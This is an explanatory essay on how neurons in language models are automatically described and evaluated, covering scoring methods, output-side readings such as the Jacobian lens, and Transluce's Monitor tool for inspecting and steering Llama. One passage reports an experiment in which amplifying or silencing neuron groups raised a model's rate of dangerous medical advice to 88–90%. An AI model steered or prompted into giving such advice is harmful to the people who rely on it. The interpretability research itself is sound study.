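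But the expert could revise descriptions using the fine-tuned simulator's scores, so the human descriptions may have adapted to that simulator as well. Fine-tuning also improves a simulator in legitimate ways, so the gap between the two simulators doesn't measure private associations. The check also doesn't show which simulator's scores are closer to those a person would get by predicting activations from the same descriptions. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting such predictions from people and training the simulator to match them.

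Paulo and colleagues compared simulation scores with human judgement more directly. People rated from 1 to 4 how well descriptions of 81 sparse dictionary features fitted particular texts. The rank correlation between their ratings and the simulation scores was 0.60. This is fairly good agreement, but many descriptions that score well could still be ones people would rate poorly.

People may also disagree about what a description means. Huang and colleagues quote one of GPT-4's descriptions, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and ask whether it includes question marks. Another mentions "pizza and related food items", which might mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. More than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A high score is evidence only that the simulator's interpretation of such phrases predicts the activations. Huang and colleagues suggest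 that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations when a lot depends on them.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Precision and recall distinguish two ways a description can be wrong. Precision is the share of inputs matching the description that also activate the neuron, and it is low when the description is too broad. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that also match the description, and it is low when the description is too narrow.

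*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision, so both measures are needed to rule out the wrong labels. Showing people a neuron's top images and asking them whether the label fits measures only recall, so "animal" would pass.

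Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of 300 of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, chosen at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched each description and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on it. They checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string matched the description.

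Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the phrases their descriptions covered. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed about half of the strings that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as "years, specifically four-digit years", was active on "1959" but not on "2003", and was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

F1 combines the two measures:

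F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Its average was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information about their neurons, but they are much less accurate than a reader might expect from scores above 0.8, even though they were the highest-scoring 0.6% in the database.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which probably lowered recall and raised precision. They also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1. A range that narrow can hide a relationship, so higher scores may still indicate better descriptions.

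A description can have low precision and still get a perfect simulation score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Its precision is 0.5. The simulator's mistake will show up only if the test texts include "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of finding at least one among OpenAI's five random excerpts is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

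So about 99.5% of the time, the random excerpts won't reveal the error. The top excerpts might, but only if one of them also mentions 2001. The same weakness lets "the word 'stop'" pass as a description of the "don't stop" neuron.

### Testing the metrics themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows how common this weakness is. The researchers started with the correct concept for each neuron and a list of the inputs that contain it, then altered the list in two ways. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, to imitate one that is too broad. A good metric should give the altered list a lower score. The researchers required a noticeable drop for more than 90% of neurons, both real ones and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

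The table shows how often the score dropped for real neurons.

| Metric | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs equally likely | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Correlation passes only when every input has the same chance of being in the test. When half the inputs are chosen because they activate the neuron most strongly, as in OpenAI's scoring, correlation often fails to penalize descriptions that are too broad. The researchers attribute this to oversampling strong activations, which makes correlation behave more like recall. The passing result therefore doesn't apply to the published scores for GPT-2 or to Transluce's.

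The researchers repeated the test using broader categories that contain the right concept, which may be a more realistic kind of error than adding random inputs, and the results were essentially the same. They also measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the output layer of a classifier. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 with evenly sampled inputs and 0.66 with the half-and-half sample.

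Sampling texts evenly is hard in practice, because a neuron that rarely fires would need a very large number of them. An easier remedy is to add near misses, like the sentences about bus stops. After trying out their own descriptions, Choi and colleagues similarly found that steering benefits from knowing which related contexts a neuron does not respond to, and they call for a score based on precision.

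### Detection, fuzzing and other scores

Paulo and colleagues replace the prediction of activation levels with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, a language model receives a description and a few excerpts, and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. For the description "words related to American football positions", marking "tight end" would be correct and marking "about" would not.

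For each feature, they used 100 excerpts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. This sampling avoids much of the bias towards strong activations. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama-3.1-70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by simulation.

The scores can disagree sharply about a single description:

| Description (shortened) | High score | Low score |
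|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to additional information | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
| URLs containing query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |

For the verbs, the model could recognise correct marks around words like "is", but such verbs occur in so many sentences that the description didn't help it pick out the activating excerpts. For the URLs, the model could easily distinguish correct marks around a link from incorrect marks around ordinary words, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the link activated the feature, and the description didn't specify them. A description can therefore get a high fuzzing score even if it is vague about context or exact position.

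Two other scores are looser measures of whether a text and a description go together. Surprisal scoring asks how much more probable a text becomes when a language model has the description:

gain = log p(text | description) − log p(text | "Various unrelated sentences")

The gain should be larger for texts that activate the feature. Embedding scoring turns the description and the texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the description than the other texts do. Both methods agreed much less with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.32) than fuzzing (0.69) or detection (0.59) did. A fifth method, intervention scoring, concerns a feature's effect on the model's output.

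Detection and fuzzing don't solve the problem of overly broad descriptions, because their inactive excerpts are random. Most of the features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random excerpt will seldom closely resemble the text that activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such excerpts can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. They propose taking harder examples from texts that activate similar features.

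### High scores from untrained models

Even an accurate description may not reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the residual stream, and had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores were about as high with random weights as with learned ones.

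A random network can still preserve patterns in its input. Suppose the vector for a token is x = Dz, where z is a long list with only a few non-zero entries, such as which words or topics are present, and D contains a direction for each entry. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same list z remains, with new directions replacing the old ones, so an SAE may be able to find it. Real networks do more than one matrix multiplication, and Heap and colleagues think random networks may also make their inputs sparser. Their small-scale experiments gave some support to both explanations but did not show which matters more.

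In a control experiment, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. High scores seem to require that a token has a consistent vector, but they don't require a trained model.

The features themselves did differ between the random and trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. With random weights, features tended to respond to one token or a few, in late layers as well as early ones. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. A description such as "the word 'stop'" can score well in either kind of model, so an average score does not show this difference.

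Earlier studies had found clearer gaps between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues cite both studies, and they saw a larger gap themselves in the smallest Pythia model. They argue that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept may come up often, whereas many words and topics are rare. This rarity, they say, gives an SAE something to find even in a random model.

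A result from Paulo and colleagues limits the criticism. When they used a random SAE on a trained language model, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, close to the 0.51 they got by assigning descriptions at random, while a trained SAE reached 0.76. So arbitrary units do not automatically score well. A high score is evidence that a unit responds to something consistent in the text, but the consistency may come from the text itself.

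Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from a randomised model, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Because they tested features and not neurons, their result doesn't show that the neurons of an untrained Llama would match Transluce's scores. It does suggest more caution about descriptions that name a single word than about those that depend on context or meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns in random directions in BERT's vector space about as often as in the 768 individual numbers of its vectors (82% and 80%), which is another reason for caution.

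### The claim a high score supports

A simulation score in Transluce's database is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a simulator predicts from the description, measured on excerpts that the explainer never received. Most of these excerpts come from the same chat and web collection and contain the neuron's most extreme activations of one polarity. The reinforcement-learning neuron's score is 0.83, so a linear rescaling of the predictions would account for about 69% of the variance in its activations on those excerpts. It is reasonable to infer that when this neuron is strongly active on similar text, the active tokens will usually be terms related to reinforcement learning.

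## What makes a neuron fire and what it does to the output: two kinds of description

A simulation score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron fires. Explaining why a model gave a certain answer also requires knowing what the firing does. Input-side descriptions cover what makes a neuron fire, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning", while output-side descriptions cover how the firing changes the model's output, such as "makes the word 'again' more likely".

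Neither description implies the other, because the weight vectors w₁ and w₂ determine a neuron's activation, while a separate output vector determines what the neuron adds. If two neurons have the same w₁ and w₂ but opposite output vectors, they fire on the same tokens. Any input-side description then fits both equally well, but one raises the score of "again" wherever the other lowers it. Two neurons can also share an output vector and fire on entirely different texts. Training may link what makes a neuron fire to what it adds, but the network's design doesn't require it.

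A real example is Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron (number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), which pushes the model towards the name on prompts about a password cracker and on prompts about the fourth Gospel. Someone who searched Transluce's descriptions for "John" to find neurons with this effect would miss it. A description of the output alone would also be incomplete, since nobody could guess from "adds 'John'" that the neuron fires on a prompt about cracking passwords.

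Sometimes a feature makes sense only when the two descriptions are combined. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. The combination suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Most evaluations concern only the input side. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists ten studies that scored descriptions by simulation and three that scored them by intervening on the model. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found that several input-side scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervention. If the same is true of neurons, then choosing the description with the best simulation score could mean choosing one that describes the neuron's effect on the output less accurately.

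### Projecting the output vector onto the vocabulary

The cheapest way to read the output side uses only the model's weights. Vocabulary projection compares a neuron's output vector v with the stored vector for each vocabulary token, just as the model does with the final residual stream:

token scores = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the matrix of stored token vectors, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the comparison. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens and asked it for a description, a method they call VocabProj. It requires one matrix multiplication per neuron and no input text.

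A negative activation swaps the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens. The "John" neuron's gate is open only for negative activations, so the neuron promotes a token that its output vector would suppress if the activation were positive. An explainer that isn't given the activation's sign could describe the wrong list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that, for simplicity, they did not distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses.

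The method also ignores anything that later layers compute from v. It assumes that v reaches the end of the model unchanged and that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as in the last. These assumptions are more plausible for a neuron in layer 28 of 32 than for one in layer 3. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, VocabProj's descriptions predicted the effects of early-layer features poorly and improved gradually with depth. A list of tokens is also of little use for a neuron whose role is hard to put into words, such as keeping track of position in a text.

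### Amplifying a neuron

A second method, TokenChange, measures the effect instead of calculating it from the weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and recorded the score of every vocabulary token at every position. They then fixed the feature's activation at a high value, ran the passages again and averaged the change in each token's score. They ranked the tokens by average change, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the top 20 and bottom 20.

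This measurement includes the neuron's effects through later layers, which VocabProj leaves out. But it assumes that a neuron forced to fire throughout random text acts much as it does when it fires naturally. A neuron that normally fires on one word in ten thousand may have a different effect in its usual context, alongside the other neurons active there. Averaging can also hide an effect that varies by context. If a neuron raises a token's score in half the contexts and lowers it equally in the others, TokenChange will show no effect on that token.

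### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates what the later layers do, on average, to a vector added at a given layer. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables:

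J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts and gives one matrix per layer. To read a neuron's output vector, a researcher multiplies it by the matrix and then compares the result with the vocabulary:

token scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ v)

If the later layers changed nothing, J_ℓ would leave v unchanged and the result would match vocabulary projection. Because the average includes later tokens, the lens can pick up words the model is inclined to use at some point, even if not next. When the researchers applied the lens to the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model counted to five, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

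The J-lens averages over contexts to separate a vector's general tendency from its use in one prompt, so it can miss an effect that exists only in special contexts. It can identify only concepts that a single token can express, although the researchers also describe extensions to longer words and phrases. Its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the noise to token positions with erratic rates of change, which corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.

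Both versions are still linear, so doubling a vector doubles its estimated effect, and the effects of two vectors add up. Real models don't always behave this way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. A neuron adds the same vector at varying strengths, so it could in principle have several effects that no single output-side description covers. But Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary neurons do.

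### Testing descriptions on both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on exemplars with those produced with VocabProj and TokenChange. They used 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 9,600 sparse dictionary features from three models. Their input test checks whether sentences written to fit a description activate the neuron more than other sentences do. Transluce's descriptions passed this test 89.8% of the time.

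Their output test works as follows:

1. Fix the feature at a high activation and let the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. Do this at four increasing strengths, which gives 12 texts.
2. Do the same with two other features chosen at random.
3. Give GPT-4o-mini the description and the three sets of texts, and ask which set fits it.

A random guess would be right a third of the time. The researchers chose the strengths so that every feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount. Otherwise, some features would barely affect the text and others would make it nonsensical.

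Exemplars gave better descriptions of what makes a feature fire, while the two output-side methods gave better descriptions of what it does to the output, with gaps as large as 15–30 percentage points. Transluce's descriptions showed the same pattern, so the sampling and scoring in that pipeline had not made up for the missing output-side evidence.

The output-side methods did surprisingly well on the input test. For the Llama neurons, VocabProj's descriptions passed 71.2% of the time and TokenChange's 74.0%, while an irrelevant description would pass about half the time at most. Neither method uses text chosen because it activates the neuron. The inputs that activate a neuron and its effects on the output therefore often share a subject, even though the architecture doesn't require it.

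The best results on the output test were only 45–50% for MLP units, compared with about 66% for residual stream features. Even the better output-side descriptions of neurons often failed to pick out the text that the neuron had influenced. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make it hard to steer with a single MLP unit. They also call the output test fairly noisy.

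The researchers combined the methods either by giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once or by joining the finished descriptions together. Combining all three methods generally beat each one alone on both tests, by 6–10 points for Gemma-2. But for the Llama neurons, Transluce's descriptions scored highest on the input test, with the combinations close behind. Descriptions written from the combined evidence tended to do better on the input test, and joined descriptions on the output test. The researchers suspect that a longer, more detailed description gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include a token that activates the feature, in which case some of the gain on the input test came from length.

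They also compared exemplar-based and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 sparse dictionary features of Gemma-2. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and in another 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the exemplar-based one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. For one of these features, the input description was about notable locations and organisations, while the output description was about self-reflection and purpose. Agreement may be rarer among neurons in general, because the researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests.

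Output-side evidence can also help when there are no exemplars. Some sparse dictionary features are "dead", meaning no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts for each using the tokens and descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one of the listed tokens. Since each feature got about 1,600 prompts, some of these successes may be due to chance, and a comparison with random tokens would help show how many.

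### Tracing causes and effects across a prompt

Exemplars show the token on which a neuron fires, but the cause may be many tokens earlier. For L23/N8079−, the neuron that fires on "is" in text about state capitals, the exemplars don't show whether "capital", "Dallas" or something else made it fire. A neuron can also affect a word the model writes much later. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the neglect of such distant causes and effects "locality bias". The paper's system, from Transluce and Stanford, replaces exemplars and vocabulary projection with "attribution profiles".

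A profile has two parts for each prompt. The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation m came from each input token i, and the output contribution estimates how much the neuron added to the score s of each candidate next token j:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = m × ∂sⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ is the vector for input token i, ∂m/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the activation m changes with that vector, and ∂sⱼ/∂m is the rate at which the candidate's score changes with the activation. Suppose m is −5 and each increase of 1 in m lowers the score of "Austin" by 0.2. The neuron's contribution is −5 × −0.2 = 1, so it raises the score of "Austin". The formula uses the activation that actually occurred, so its sign is known.

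Rates of change are exact only for small changes, and a neuron's activation is not small. The researchers therefore hold the nonlinear parts of the model, such as the SiLU gates, at the values they took on the prompt, and treat the rest as linear. They also keep each attention block drawing on the same tokens. So if "Dallas" matters because it changes where the model attends, the profile leaves out that effect.

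To find out how often distant tokens cause a neuron to fire, Arora and colleagues randomly sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they found the 20 strongest exemplars of each polarity in 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, and computed the input attributions. The nearest eight tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the attribution went to tokens further back.

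Early layers had the most distant effects on the output. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the next token was at a position before the immediately preceding token. An explainer that works from exemplars is given the surrounding text but has to infer which parts mattered.

Input attributions, like exemplars, have one number for each token, so Arora and colleagues could reuse the explainer and simulator that Transluce released in 2024. The double braces now mark the tokens that caused the neuron to fire, instead of the tokens on which it fired. Candidate next tokens don't appear in the prompt, so the output descriptions needed a new procedure. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the prompts and each candidate's contribution, rescaled to between −10 and 10, and writes a description. The same model then predicts the contributions from the description, and the score is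 again a correlation.

ADAG describes groups of neurons with similar profiles, not single neurons. The researchers compared its descriptions with human ones on eight groups that people had previously picked out by hand. These groups belong to the circuit that produces the answer "Austin" when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert got the same evidence as the explainers.

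| Group | Input side, machine | Input side, human | Output side, machine | Output side, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
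| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

On the input side, the expert and the machine had nearly equal average scores, but the expert did better on all three "say" groups, whose names refer to an output. The triggers for these groups may be the hardest to describe. On the output side, the machine had a large lead, partly because its score is the best of 20 attempts and the same model wrote and simulated the output-side descriptions. A person may also describe an effect correctly but leave out details that a simulator needs to predict a number for every candidate.

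Ablation can check labels without a simulator. ADAG formed 64 groups from the whole set of capital questions. Before ablation, Llama's probability of answering "Austin" to the Dallas question was 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both effects fit the labels. Removing most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers.

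The researchers then studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains that earlier advice was "ridiculous" and asks in a hurry about five leftover pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses. Doubling the activations of a group of 23 neurons triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised this to 90%, and setting them to zero lowered it to 12%. Someone reading an input-side description that mentioned only the word "ridiculous" would have no reason to suspect that these neurons affect medical advice. Setting a 13-neuron group labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%, but also increased the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%.

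Labels that combine the two sides can still mislead. Setting a third group, "urgent medication reminders", to zero stopped the harmful advice completely. Arora and colleagues concluded that in this case the group seems to be responsible for following instructions in general, although its label suggests a medical role.

### One output vector, many contexts

Polysemanticity also means different things for a neuron's input and its output. A neuron can fire in many unrelated contexts, but its direct contribution to the output is always a multiple of the same vector. On the output side, the neuron is polysemantic if that vector represents several concepts.

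Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. By this measure, the "John" neuron has one role despite its unrelated inputs. This is a substantial answer to the objection that neurons mix concepts, at least for someone who wants to know what a neuron adds. But someone who sees only that the neuron is active still can't tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

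The 1% figure covers only concepts added at the same time, so it doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept through its positive polarity and an unrelated one through its negative polarity in another context. The figure also depends on what counts as unrelated. If 1% of Llama's neurons added two unrelated concepts, that would still be nearly 4,600 neurons. The J-lens could also miss a second concept if no single token expresses it, or if it appears in the early layers, where the lens is noisy.

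Shone and Dunlap also addressed the objection that neurons in different layers are hard to compare because representations change from layer to layer. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The reason for using a J-lens is that directions change their meaning between an early layer and the end of the model. Both can be true if most of that change happens near the beginning and end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some support for this, since coherent concepts appeared in the J-lens only after an initial band of layers, and in the last few layers they were replaced by what the model was about to output.

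The third finding is that it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as one would expect if facts are spread across neurons. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. The "John" neuron may be only one of many that help the model name the author of the fourth Gospel, so ablating it alone might not change the answer. To understand how the model recalls such a fact, a person would need to find the other neurons active on the same prompt and read their descriptions together.

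## Monitor and other public interfaces for inspecting and steering a model

A database of 917,504 neuron descriptions isn't much help by itself to someone puzzled by a chatbot's answer, because they don't know which neurons to look up. An observability interface runs the model on the user's own prompt, selects a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands, groups those with similar descriptions, and shows each description next to the exemplars it came from. Some interfaces also let the user change activations and run the model again to test a guess about a neuron.

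Monitor, which Transluce released in October 2024 along with its neuron descriptions, lets users inspect and steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a comment on the launch announcement, one user described asking Llama how many rs there are in "berry". Llama answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. The user suppressed those neurons, and Llama gave the right answer, two.

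The commenter had been trying to debug letter counting with SAEs for a while before this worked. But the result covers only one question about one word, and two is a fairly likely guess for a five-letter word. A more convincing test would apply the same repair to words with one or three r's, and check whether silencing the same number of unrelated neurons works just as well.

### Ranking neurons by activation

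Monitor can rank neurons in two ways. In activation mode, it divides each neuron's activation by an extreme quantile of that neuron's activations, a level the neuron hardly ever exceeds:

score = activation / extreme quantile

A hypothetical neuron with an activation of 5 and an extreme quantile of 20 scores 0.25. Another with an activation of only 2 but an extreme quantile of 2.5 scores 0.8, so it ranks higher.

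The division is necessary because raw activations aren't comparable between neurons. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w₂ by ten and dividing its output vector by ten would leave the model's behavior unchanged but make the activation ten times as high. The quantile would also be ten times as high, so the score wouldn't change.

A high score means that a neuron is unusually active for that neuron. It may still have little effect on the answer, because its output vector may be tiny or later layers may not use it. The score also depends on the texts used to compute the quantile. If a neuron responds to something rare in those texts, its quantile may be low, and the neuron will then score high whenever a user mentions that subject.

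### Ranking neurons by attribution

In attribution mode, the user picks a token in the conversation, and Monitor estimates how much each neuron contributed to the model's choice of that token:

attribution = a × ∂log p / ∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, p is the probability of the chosen token, and ∂log p / ∂a is the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability changes with the activation. If the activation is 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the attribution is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Adding 0.6 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e^0.6, or about 1.8. By this estimate, the neuron made the token about 1.8 times as likely as it would have been with the activation at zero.

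The estimate assumes that the gradient stays at 0.2 as the activation falls from 3 to 0, and nobody has set the neuron to zero to check the result. But it takes far less compute than ablation, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every neuron at once, while ablating the neurons one by one would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

The assumption fails badly when the model is confident. Suppose only two answers are possible, "Austin" at 99% and "Texas" at 1%, and a neuron with an activation of 10 adds 0.5 to the score of "Austin" for each unit of activation. The log-probability of "Austin" can barely rise any further, so the gradient is only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and the attribution is 0.05, which implies that removing the neuron would lower the probability of "Austin" by a factor of about 1.05. But removing it would actually lower the score of "Austin" by 5, which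 would cut its probability to about 40%. When a model is confidently wrong, neurons with small attributions may therefore still contribute heavily to the mistake.

Log-probability also mixes two kinds of contribution. If s(k) is the model's score for token k, the gradient for "Austin" is

∂log p(Austin) / ∂a = ∂s(Austin) / ∂a − Σ p(k) × ∂s(k) / ∂a

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The table compares two invented neurons, each with an activation of 3, when "Austin" has a probability of 60% and "Texas" 40%.

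| Effect of one unit of activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the score of "Austin" by 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowers the score of "Texas" by 0.5 | 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6 |

The interpretability company Goodfire had this problem with a similar interface it built a month before Monitor. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the mixture was confusing to interpret, so the researchers used the chosen token's score minus the average score of all tokens. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, the first neuron in the table would then get an attribution of about 1.5 and the second almost zero.

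I think Monitor's formula is better for explaining why a model chose one answer over another, because suppressing "Texas" can help produce "Austin" as much as promoting "Austin" does. Goodfire's version has an advantage for choosing what to steer, because every unit near the top of the list directly favours the chosen token. With either formula, a user who reads only a neuron's input-side description has to guess how the neuron contributed to the answer.

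### The linter

In programming, a linter is a tool that flags suspicious lines of code. Monitor has a linter that looks for suspicious groups of neurons, in these steps:

1. A language model condenses the neurons' descriptions into shorter phrases.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, with a threshold of 0.6 for how close they must be.
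4. A language model names the clusters and rates how coherent they are. Monitor shows the coherent ones that contain at least three neurons.

Monitor also filters the neurons it displays by a model's judgement of relevance. Relevance is hard to judge when the purpose is to find mistakes. Rupees have nothing to do with spelling "berry", so a filter that kept only neurons with fitting descriptions would have removed the evidence in that case. Keeping only neurons with unrelated descriptions would miss mistakes that come from ordinary concepts.

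Shortening a description can remove the part that matters. The description of L23/N8079−, the neuron that helps Llama answer with a state capital, refers to the word "is" in text about state capitals. It would join a cluster about grammar if shortened to "the word 'is'", or one about geography if shortened to "state capitals".

Clustering is based on the wording of descriptions, so neurons with opposite effects on the output can end up in the same cluster. Some clusters will also appear by chance. If 1% of all neuron descriptions mention dates, 300 neurons picked at random will include about three date neurons, enough for a cluster. Before concluding that the model is processing dates, a user would want to know whether date neurons are more common among the selected neurons than in the whole database.

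Because of the minimum of three, the linter can miss a single neuron that largely determines the model's answer. Arora and colleagues could flip the answer to most of their capital questions by changing L23/N8079− alone. A neuron like that would still appear in the ranked list, but the linter would flag it only if at least two others had similar descriptions.

The coherence rating then favours clusters that a language model scores as sensible. To produce a cluster name such as "Indian currency", one model summarises each neuron's exemplars, a second step shortens each summary, and a third summarises several of the shortened summaries together. The name is a decent guide to where to look, but to find out what the neurons respond to, the user has to open them and read the exemplars.

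### Steering with a typed phrase

To steer the model, the user types a phrase such as "Indian currency". Monitor embeds the phrase and finds the neurons whose descriptions are closest to it, using 500 neurons to silence the concept or 50 to strengthen it. It then clamps those neurons' activations to a fixed value at tokens the user chooses.

These numbers stay the same regardless of how many neurons actually respond to the topic. If only 40 neurons respond to Indian currency, silencing the topic also silences 460 others. This changes little, because most neurons are already close to zero at most tokens. Strengthening is riskier, since it adds a neuron's output vector whether or not it suits the context. That would be a good reason to select fewer neurons.

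Goodfire's experience suggests another reason for the difference. Adjusting one of its sparse dictionary features was usually enough to turn a concept up, but suppressing a behaviour often required adjusting several. The researchers often found "echo" features that responded to similar inputs. They suspected that later layers may amplify a strengthened feature but restore a removed one, though they did not test this explanation directly.

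Typing a phrase selects neurons by what makes them fire, but users usually care about what the neurons do. Typing "John", for example, would miss Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron. For their safety applications, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using exemplars, descriptions and J-lens readings of the output vectors. The similarity search resembles Monitor's rule but also uses evidence about the neurons' outputs.

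Then there is the freedom to keep trying. The user chooses the phrase, the tokens and whether to silence or strengthen. If any one attempt has a 10% chance of correcting an answer by luck, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

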